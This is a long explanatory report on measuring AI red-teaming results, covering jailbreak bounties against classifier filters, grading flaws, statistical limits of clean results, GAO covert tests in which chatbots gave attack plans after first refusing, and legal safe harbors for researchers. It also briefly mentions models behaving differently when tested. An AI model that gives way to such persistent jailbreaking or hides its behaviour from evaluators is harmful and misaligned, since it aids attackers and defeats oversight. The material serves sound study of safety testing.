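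The production version has the lowest rate of discoveries, but that rate is based on a single finding in 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. If this version were no better than the two-stage system, and discoveries came at random at a steady rate, the expected number would be 1.7, and testers would find one or none about 48 percent of the time. Even with a filter as weak as the last generation, they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The production version may well be stronger, but these counts are too small to establish that. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the production version adds less than a twentieth of the computing that the last generation did.

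### Who decides that an attack worked

Anthropic uses a language model to grade the answers because there are hundreds of thousands of conversations, too many for people to read carefully. For each question, the company collects answers from a helpful-only model and has a model turn them into a rubric, a list of the key facts a useful answer would contain. The grader then checks how many of those facts appear in the answer a tester submits.

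Participants in the first round learned to exploit the scoring. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers used the right technical vocabulary but gave too little information for anyone to act on. They conclude that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which in this case seemed to be the scoring. If so, the filter was better than its scores suggest. But the finding also weakens the test, because participants who were working to satisfy the grader spent less time trying to defeat the filter.

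Graders also make mistakes in the other direction. During the public challenge, the grader refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of all submissions. That share is small, but only four of the 339 participants won, so a few wrong decisions could change the main result. Anthropic regraded the two participants who had passed seven levels and failed the eighth.

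The attack success rate depends just as much on which attacks are included. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the prompts from the bounty round on several systems. Claude without classifiers gave a violating answer to about 14 percent of them, but this is little evidence that Claude was safe, because the helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, did so for only 16 percent. Both rates were low probably because participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. In the automated test, where the researchers had removed any attack that failed against a helpful-only model, 86 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude without classifiers. The two tests used different releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of prompts.

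*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper of January 2026, treats it as an open question when the rate of successful attacks measures a system's safety at all. It also notes that automated testing has blurred the line between red teaming and benchmarks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results can change significantly with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. If a company reports a lower rate than last year, its model may be safer or its test may have been easier.

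### Why harmless requests belong in the score

A filter that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of zero. The prototype in the first bounty round blocked too many messages, so its clean result is weak evidence that a usable filter could do as well. Later versions refused far fewer ordinary requests, with rates of 0.38 percent and 0.05 percent, or 3,800 and 500 refusals per million.

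Anthropic measured the 0.38 percent increase on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues also found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry. A chemistry student could therefore trigger the filter often even if the average increase is small and most customers never notice it.

The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how their employer, Scale AI, handles it. Graders rate the request before they see the answer, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. The same working tool counts as a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check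 their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Scale writes requests on the same topic in four ways to see whether the model's caution rises with the risk.

In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts on each of six models. A language model marked an answer as a violation if the answer helped with an attack and was specific enough to act on. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, had the highest violation rate, at 44 percent. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16 percent, and the two best stayed under 1 percent.

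These percentages leave out much of what Oathout and colleagues recommend. They use the simpler definition of a violation, so a model that refused all 1,849 prompts would have ranked first. Each prompt was also a single message, although Oathout and colleagues advise testing models as coding agents and scoring whole conversations, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public agencies, so it has a commercial interest in persuading readers that models differ widely and that scoring takes expertise. The gap between 44 percent and 1 percent is so large that the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain all of it, but smaller differences between models deserve less trust.

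### What a clean result proves

The pharmacy's tester, in the example at the start, ran 50 clean conversations, meaning conversations without a violation, and could not rule out a violation rate of just under 6 percent. With 300 clean attempts, that limit falls to about 1 percent, because a chatbot with a true rate of 1 percent would pass all 300 with a probability of 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. Statisticians estimate the limit by dividing three by the number of clean attempts, a shortcut called the rule of three. She would need about 3,000 clean attempts to get the limit down to 0.1 percent.

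A 1 percent success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 percent, so the chance of at least one success is 63 percent.

In the spring of 2025 Gray Swan, the company that later tested Astra, held a much larger public competition with the UK AI Security Institute to attack AI agents. It covered 22 agents in 44 scenarios modeled on real uses, and any breach of an agent's rules counted, whereas Anthropic was looking for one method that worked on everything. The organizers' paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports that participants made about 1.8 million attempts and more than 60,000 succeeded, a rate of about 3.3 percent. If every attempt had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

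All of this arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, but human attackers read a refusal, guess what caused it and change their approach. If 300 attempts all rest on the same mistaken idea, the tester learns little more from their failure than from a single failure. Once an attacker finds a method that works, the next attempt will probably work too, so the chance of success can jump from nearly zero to nearly one. An average over all attempts does not show the chance of success either before or after that jump.

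Kaur (2026) therefore concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning without knowing what the first person learned. Kaur expects the most common misuse of her method to be counting every prompt as a trial, which makes a clean result look much stronger than it is.

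The sample size in Anthropic's first round is closer to the 183 participants than to the many thousands of queries they sent. If each participant counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.6 percent on the chance that a similar person would find a universal jailbreak in a similar amount of time. In the public challenge, one entrant in 339 succeeded, or 0.3 percent. If the prototype had been equally easy to break, there would still have been about a 58 percent chance that all 183 participants failed. This is only an illustration, because the systems and participants differed, but it shows how the same filter could withstand 183 skilled people and then fail against 339 members of the public.

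### Kaur's case for stating the limits

Kaur thinks clean results have some value. She measures a result's value by how much it should change the mind of someone unsure whether a model is safe. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers at rate p and an acceptable one at half that rate, a clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

If an unsafe model fails on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 percent, a run of 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark) without a failure is about 14 times as likely with the acceptable model. Someone who was 50 percent sure that the model was acceptable should then be about 93 percent sure. For a harm ten times rarer, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely with the acceptable model, and confidence should rise from 50 to about 56 percent. Kaur calculates that if failures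 are rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds that the model is unsafe. If the worst harms are that rare, developers need other kinds of evidence about them.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, the same reduction as from about 4,400 clean prompts for a harm with a rate of 0.1 percent. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. The success rate against unsafe models is 90 percent in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't determine how much a failed attack should lower the odds. Kaur wants developers to try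 each procedure on a model they know to be unsafe and to publish how often it succeeds.

Anthropic has a rough check on how often its bounties miss flaws, because three of the four filters in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison are known to be breakable. Participants found universal jailbreaks in two of them but missed those in the two-stage system. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. But if participants find a universal jailbreak in two out of three breakable filters, and never report one where none exists, a clean result is three times as likely from a filter without a universal jailbreak as from a filter with one. Someone who thought a filter had a 50 percent chance of having no universal jailbreak would raise that to 75 percent after a clean result. The production version received fewer queries than any of the others, so its clean result is probably weaker evidence than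 this estimate suggests.

Kaur admits that her method needs numbers nobody has measured well, including how often unsafe models fail and how often an attack would succeed against an acceptable one. The percentages in her example campaigns are illustrative, and the mathematics she uses is decades old. Her main point doesn't depend on exact values, though, because 520 prompts is so far short of the number needed to test for a very rare harm. A developer that now reports no harmful answers to 520 prompts could easily report "no more than 0.57 percent, with 95 percent confidence" instead.

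### Claims that no set of answers can settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that red teaming and other behavioral tests, which examine only a model's outputs, cannot verify what goes on inside the model or how it will act over a long period. Yet rules for AI increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has limited capacity to cause catastrophe. They call the difference between the access that rules require and the access that testers can get the "audit gap". They use "fragile assurance" for cases where the evidence does not support the safety claim based on it.

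The argument is strong when a model might behave differently during a test. Apollo's difficulty with Astra is an example, and more prompts would not have solved it. Kaur reaches a similar view through different reasoning, arguing that if a model recognizes a test and follows one policy throughout, thousands of answers reveal only that policy.

This objection applies much less to Anthropic's filter. The claim there is that people cannot get certain information out of Claude, and attacking the system is the natural way to test a claim about output. Whether a classifier blocks text about weapons does not depend on good intentions. The bounty results are limited by too few independent attempts and imperfect scoring, both of which more and better testing could improve. Behavioral tests can also disprove a claim of safety, even one about hidden objectives, because a single clear case of bad behavior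 is enough.

### The government's covert tests

In November 2026, news outlets reported that four popular chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. The stories stem from a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies the report as GAO-27-108814, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, dated October 16 and released on November 18. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had requested the investigation.

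GAO investigators posed as ordinary users in the spring of 2026 without telling the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). They tested the consumer versions of the four most used platforms, randomly assigning two to a scenario meant to cause mass casualties and two to one meant to damage the electrical grid. Each platform refused at first but supplied a plan within 12 hours. The GAO labeled the platforms A to D, so readers cannot tell which gave which answers, and it withheld its prompts and some details of the plans. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, describing a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish.

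Human auditors, rather than a language model, judged the results. They did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts, and they called the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists the limits that the GAO set out. The GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, but did not claim that an attack would succeed or test every instruction. Some of the answers contained errors. The sample was not statistically representative, and the scenarios differed between platforms, so the results cannot be used to rank them.

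Four successes out of four are convincing evidence that a persistent user could get past the safeguards of these products as they were in the spring of 2026, but weak evidence of how often an attempt works. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* describes a test in which researchers at the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,400 prompts to 27 models without following up. About a third of the answers would have helped a terrorist. A model can do well on single prompts like these and still give way after hours of effort. Claude scored highest of the four major chatbots, but the researchers had tested a paid, more advanced version of it and only the lightest consumer setting of the others.

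Anthropic questioned whether the GAO had shown that AI offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Anthropic's objection applies to most red teaming. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the practice of ending an exercise as soon as harmful content appears, which does not show whether a user could do anything with it. The GAO went further by consulting experts, but it had no comparison group.

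RAND's *Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* describes an older experiment with a comparison group. Several dozen researchers worked in small teams for seven weeks on plans for a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and others had only the internet, and expert reviewers found no significant difference between their plans. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, so the result is no longer good evidence about the risk, but Anthropic could have answered its question with the same design.

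OpenAI objected that the GAO had not always separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. It also reran the requests behind 325 of the answers on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. The GAO's report does not independently verify that test. Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, also pointed to newer models or stronger safeguards.

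The GAO also recorded how the companies reacted to the suspicious conversations. Two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended. Anthropic's demo could not test for such reactions because it did not include account monitoring.

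## Researchers who test without permission and the call for a safe harbor

The GAO investigators did not ask the developers for permission before testing the four chatbots, and academics and journalists usually don't either. The terms of use they accept forbid much of this testing. A developer can enforce those terms by closing an account and, in principle, by suing for breach of contract.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers should promise not to use either power against people who test in good faith. Good-faith research is testing meant to find and report flaws, not exploit them, and done with care to avoid harm. The 23 authors, most of them university researchers, took a definition that the US Department of Justice wrote for security research in 2022 and extended it to any output that a developer's usage policy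 forbids, so that it would cover testing for hate speech from a chatbot as well as for break-ins.

### What seven developers allowed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers. The table gives their main ratings as of March 2024. "Partly" in the safe harbor column means the company made some commitment to researchers but did not offer full legal protection for work beyond security flaws.

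| Developer and model | Researcher access program | Security bug bounty | Safe harbor | Describes how it enforces its policy | Gives reasons for enforcement | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google, Gemini | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
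| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere, Command | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |

Individual cells in the table may be unreliable, because the paper contradicts itself in places. Its text lists Anthropic among the companies with a bug bounty, and its appendix omits Cohere from the companies with an access program.

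The safe harbor column matters most, and no company got full marks in it. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a promise gives researchers little protection, because a company embarrassed by their research also decides whether the promise applies. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if the tester reported any violation immediately, but made no explicit legal promise.

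OpenAI came closest to offering the safe harbor the paper called for. In late January 2024, after reading a draft, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope ambiguous. They had emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy exempted and received no reply.

According to the paper, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers can't tell how many cases there were. They also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. Even loose enforcement is a concern, because a researcher who loses an account also loses the means to do other, permitted work with the same model.

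*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* describes how this uncertainty affected its authors and their colleagues. Many researchers wait for someone else to try a kind of test first, then stay close to what that person did. Some choose milder attacks, or test text when images would be more revealing. Others share a finding only with personal contacts because they don't know what they may publish. Much of the work concentrates on OpenAI's popular models and on Llama 2, which researchers can run on their own computers without an account that anyone could suspend. In a talk of the same name, Longpre added that some fear that testing a company's models could hurt their chances of getting a job there.

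Official access programs did not solve the problem. Applicants had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and some programs never notified the applicants they rejected.

This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who went ahead with their research, as the paper acknowledges. The sample leaves out anyone the terms deterred entirely, so it cannot show how much research they prevented. There is also less evidence of lawsuits than of suspensions. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from computer security and social media. Their closest example from AI is OpenAI's argument, in a copyright case, that *The New York Times* had hacked its product.

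Social media platforms sent researchers cease-and-desist letters and closed their accounts, but outsiders could still see many of the posts. A chatbot's answers are visible only to the person who asked for them, so a developer that closes a researcher's account has more control over what the public learns than a social network that does the same.

### Reid Southen and Midjourney

The paper names only one person whose account was suspended: Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote it. Southen tested Midjourney's image generator and reported, with Gary Marcus, that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without giving a warning or a reason. It gave no refunds, and lost subscriptions in such cases soon cost hundreds of dollars. Opening another account was difficult because the company also banned credit cards and email addresses.

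Midjourney also changed its terms to warn users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read the change as a penalty for research like Southen's. The clause does not mention testing, but the only way to show that a generator copies protected images is to make it copy some, and a company could call that knowing infringement.

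The paper gives only the researcher's side of the dispute. Even so, Southen's case shows why a developer's own judgment of good faith protects researchers poorly. His findings were more useful to artists with a copyright claim than to Midjourney, which had a financial reason to want him to stop. Longpre and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 2 license also ended a user's access if model outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

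### What the proposal asks of both sides

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part, and a developer could adopt either without the other.

Under the legal safe harbor, the developer would promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, a researcher who follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets the rules for testing a system and reporting its flaws. The developer would treat the research as authorized under US computer-crime law, give up any claim under copyright law's ban on circumvention, and waive the terms of use that forbid the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition to be that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith.

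None of this would bind a prosecutor, and in some places producing some kinds of images is a crime even to test a model. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to write guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own.

The technical part deals with account suspensions, because a company can end a project by closing an account even if it never sues. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts engaged in good-faith research, even when the research is against its interests. It would also offer a research access program with independent and timely review, a transparent appeals process, and reinstatement for researchers it had wrongly penalized. The authors argue that without these protections, honest researchers avoid investigating flaws that malicious users can still exploit.

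In return, researchers would have to follow conditions that mostly come from computer security. If the pharmacy from the earlier example adopted the proposal, a customer could test whether its chatbot would change the dose of a prescription medicine, but only on the systems the pharmacy had listed. If she succeeded, she would have to report it promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She would not be allowed to disrupt the website or make it work worse for other customers. If the chatbot showed her another patient's prescription, she would have to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

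The 90-day period suits ordinary software better than AI models. A software company can usually fix faulty code in that time. OpenAI writes in its security bounty rules that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", so a jailbreak may still work when the period ends. Ninety days would be a poor default for a method that extracts weapons instructions, but the proposal allows for stricter rules on the most dangerous exploits, and the parties can agree on a longer wait.

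### Whether malicious users would pose as researchers

The obvious objection is that anyone who wanted dangerous information could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues give two replies, each of which applies to a different part of their proposal.

The safe harbor's protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. According to the authors' own summary, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, research that was already illegal or that ignored responsible disclosure would not qualify. Someone who sold a jailbreak to criminals would have no report to the developer to show a judge, so the safe harbor would not help him.

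This is a good answer for lawsuits, because courts look at past behavior anyway and a false claim of good faith gains the claimant little. It is much weaker for suspensions. When a filter flags a user's questions about nerve agents, the developer has to decide at once whether to suspend the account. Waiting 90 days to see whether the user files a report would defeat the purpose of monitoring accounts. Longpre and colleagues accept this and say that an exemption may need review in advance, or at least when a suspension looks unfair.

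Their second reply is that a trusted third party could do the vetting. Universities, nonprofits or government bodies would decide which researchers get access and would answer for any misuse. The developer could trace misuse through the access keys it issued to each organization. Meta already had a similar arrangement for its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. For AI, the authors suggest starting with the partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program through which developers and nonprofits share computing resources.

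An appendix to the paper sketches how this could work day to day:

1. The researcher registers a plan before testing, with names, affiliation, account key, timeline and the forbidden topics that the work will touch.
2. If the developer's monitoring flags an account, staff look for a matching registration. Without one, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is a registration, they check that the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, that the violations fit the plan, and that there is no sign of a breach of the disclosure rules.
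4. If they suspend the account anyway, the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a fixed deadline, such as 30 days.

The authors expect this to exclude the vast majority of malicious users. They are probably right, since faking a university department's endorsement of a research plan is harder than telling a chatbot that a request is for research. A dishonest student or a stolen key would remain a risk.

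The procedure would also exclude many honest people. Southen, the paper's own example, is an artist and might not have had the backing of a recognized institution. A reporter is unlikely to tell a company in advance what she plans to expose. Registration would have ruled out a covert test like the GAO's. A developer that knows which accounts belong to testers could give them safer answers than other users get.

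Longpre and colleagues also see a danger that companies would choose few partners and leave out their critics. They concede that their proposal needs to address counterarguments more fully and offer more evidence about its effects.

A single rule for all subjects makes little sense because the harm from trusting the wrong person varies so much between them. If a developer leaves an account open for someone who says they are testing for bias, copied images or bad advice about medicines, and that person turns out to be lying, little harm is done. Reviewing such cases afterwards would protect Southen and the reporter. Where a single good answer could help someone build a weapon, vetting testers in advance is justified even though it excludes some people.

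### What the campaign achieved

The paper appeared in March 2024 with an open letter urging companies to adopt both protections. According to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), the letter objected to policies that "can chill independent evaluation". In June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the argument to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). They pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect people who look for security flaws, but had done nothing comparable for AI safety research. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

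OpenAI had gone furthest in early 2024, so its later rules are a fair measure of how much the campaign achieved. They are spread over several documents. Individual users agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which incorporates its *Usage policies* (2026), last revised effective November 20. The security bounty runs on Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty, for safety flaws, and in July OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological jailbreaks a continuing private program.

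| OpenAI document | What it forbids or leaves out | What it offers researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of Use, January 2026 | Bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" | An appeal against suspension |
| Usage policies, November 2026 | "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners; an appeal |
| Security bounty, rules as of November 2025 | Jailbreaks, which are out of scope and earn nothing | A safe harbor for "model issues research" that follows the rules |
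| Safety bounty, March 2026 | Jailbreaks | Payment for certain flaws in agents, account controls and the protection of OpenAI's secrets |
| Biological bounty, July 2026 | Anyone whose application OpenAI has not accepted | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, under a confidentiality agreement |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* list "unsolicited safety testing" among prohibited uses, in the same group as weapons development and threats, but do not define it. On an ordinary reading it means testing that OpenAI did not ask for, which describes nearly all academic red teaming of ChatGPT. A copy of the policies from November 2025 has the same phrase, so the ban, read literally, applied to the GAO, the US government's auditor, when it ran its covert test in the spring of 2026.

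Another passage in OpenAI's current policies allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but it comes at the end of the rules against using its models to train competing ones and permits such work only "within these boundaries". A researcher would be unwise to treat it as permission to attempt jailbreaks.

The June 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars business customers from bypassing safety mitigations, in almost the same words as the terms for individuals. The individual terms also forbid automated extraction of output, which makes it hard to run thousands of prompts through the consumer product even if none is an attack.

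Loose enforcement gives researchers no legal security either. Under OpenAI's Terms of Use, failing to enforce a provision does not waive the company's right to enforce it later, so an academic who has tested ChatGPT for years without trouble cannot rely on that history.

A suspended user can appeal to OpenAI's support team. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company may tell users why it acted and may reconsider if they supply more information. Longpre and colleagues had asked for an outside reviewer and a deadline, but the Terms of Use guarantee neither. Users who have not opted out must take most disputes to private arbitration. The exceptions include requests for a court order to stop unauthorized use of the service, which are more likely to help OpenAI than a researcher.

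It is unclear whether the safe harbor in OpenAI's security bounty overrides the company's ban on unsolicited testing. In the bounty rules, OpenAI authorizes testing that complies with them, promises protection for research on "model issues", and gives the rules precedence over other agreements that conflict with them. That seems to override the ban. But the rules also limit participants to testing systems that are in scope, and describe problems with the content of prompts and responses as "strictly out of scope". A researcher could argue that this affects only payment. OpenAI could answer that its usage policies are newer and apply as written. A doctoral student without a lawyer can't be sure who would win, and the 2024 proposal was meant to remove this kind of uncertainty.

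OpenAI now pays for some work that a traditional security bounty would reject. Its safety bounty covers attacks in which an outsider plants text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. For jailbreaks, the company refers researchers to private programs like the biological one. Researchers who join must accept OpenAI's choice of target and its secrecy, while those outside the programs have no clear permission to test. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers that security researchers use to track flaws and get credit for finding them.

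Anthropic's approach has similar limits. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) calls external testing "crucial for building a safe AI ecosystem", and the company has paid outsiders well for breaking its classifiers. For other researchers, Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Researchers must also notify the company before disclosing a flaw, although Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

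The "minimally required" rule makes sense for a software flaw, because one demonstration proves the flaw exists and repeating it may do damage. The rule fits red teaming poorly, because a careful researcher could break it just by collecting a large enough sample to measure how often a model fails.

### HackerOne's standard promise

If every developer writes its own safe harbor, researchers have to interpret each one. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne announced a common text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). An organization that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of use. It also promises to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized research. These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

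HackerOne had already introduced a safe harbor for conventional security research in 2022. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A chatbot that gives dangerous advice may have no security flaw in the usual sense. The new text therefore covers attempts to get around safeguards, unintended outputs and tests of a model's general reliability, according to *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide for customers.

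Under the guide, an organization should also not have sole discretion to decide that a researcher acted in bad faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established practice in security research, and the organization cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. This is a clear improvement on the policies that Anthropic and Meta had in 2024, but the guide does not name anyone to settle a dispute that continues after both sides have consulted that practice.

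HackerOne's guide describes its framework as aligned with the earlier recommendations of Klyman and colleagues and of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. Longpre and colleagues quote a related 2023 suggestion from the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, that the norms of computer security should eventually apply to reports of misaligned AI behavior. Those norms include allowing time to fix a problem before it is published and not retaliating against the person who reports it.

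A HackerOne customer adopts the AI safe harbor by selecting "Yes" in its program settings. Its page then shows a badge, and only HackerOne's staff can switch the option off. The older safe harbor is on by default for new programs, but a company has to opt in to the AI version. Adopting it does not change which systems a program covers, so a company could display the badge and still leave its main chatbot out of scope.

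HackerOne's announcement does not name any AI developer that has adopted the framework. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the framework. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over their own research programs, and neither company answered its request for comment. OpenAI runs its security bounty on a rival platform, but it could still put the same promises in its own rules.

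The announcement contains no promise to keep a researcher's account open. An exemption from the terms of use might give a suspended researcher a good argument, but it does not create an appeals process or require the developer to reinstate the account. For most researchers, this omission matters more than the promise about lawsuits, because suspension is the penalty developers have actually used.

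The framework also applies only to AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, and many companies build their products on someone else's model. If the pharmacy adopted HackerOne's text and its chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, the pharmacy could authorize the customer at home to attack the chatbot, but it could not waive OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards. Her prompts would reach OpenAI through the pharmacy's account, and OpenAI could suspend that account for a test the pharmacy had authorized.

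## The refused exemption from US copyright law's ban on circumvention

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to give up any claim under US copyright law's ban on circumvention, which means getting past a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Each such promise covers only one company, but the federal government can lift the ban for a whole category of research. A 2023 petition asked it to do so for research on generative AI. The government refused in October 2024, largely because the official in charge thought the ban probably did not apply to the research.

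### How Section 1201 works

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans people from circumventing measures that "effectively" control access to copyrighted works. People circumvent a measure if they decrypt a work, or avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure controls access effectively if, in its ordinary operation, a user must apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is the standard example.

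A person can violate Section 1201 without infringing copyright. A documentary maker may be entitled to use a short excerpt from a film, but without an exemption she would break the law by decrypting the disc to get it. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress considers temporary exemptions for lawful uses that the ban obstructs. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects evidence from the public and recommends which exemptions to grant. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban itself hinders a lawful use, or probably will within the next three years.

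Documentary makers and people doing good-faith security research have exemptions of this kind. AI researchers doubted that the security exemption covered them, because a flaw such as racial bias is not necessarily a security flaw.

### How the request grew from bias to "trustworthiness"

Jonathan Weiss filed the original petition, warning of "inherent biases" in generative AI models, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). He wanted researchers to be allowed to get around access controls on these models solely to study bias. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the recommendation by Register Shira Perlmutter, reports that Weiss proposed no legal wording and did not take part in the hearings, so other groups shaped the request.

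HackerOne, the policy company OpenPolicy and the industry group Hacking Policy Council argued that the exemption should also cover other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Council first called this "alignment" research. A group of academics that included Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre preferred "trustworthiness", which they considered broader and more common, and the Council adopted it. By August 2024 the Council and the academics were asking for protection of good-faith research "not limited to security or safety", according to the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024).

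The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner each wrote a letter stressing the value of the research. Cohen quotes Warner calling the work "essential to ensuring public safety and equity" in *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*.

The opponents that Perlmutter lists are ACT | The App Association, a trade group for software companies; Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners; and DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The list names no AI developer. The disc licensors feared that an exemption for any device running AI would cover players and televisions, since manufacturers were adding AI to them. A lawyer for the copyright owners said it could cover "any computer under the sun".

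The opponents also made two narrower objections, which proved more important. They said that the supporters had not identified any access control that researchers needed to circumvent, and that the real obstacle was the terms of use, which the Copyright Office has no power to waive.

### The class that Perlmutter considered

Perlmutter first narrowed the request to what the evidence supported. The class she analyzed was computer programs that are components of generative AI systems. It was limited to good-faith trustworthiness research on hosted systems, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, which people use over the internet while the provider runs them on its own computers.

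She accepted the broad purpose and saw no reason to treat bias separately. In one study the supporters cited, researchers had tried jailbreaks in 13 forbidden areas, including hate speech, fraud and health advice, and their methods hardly changed with the subject.

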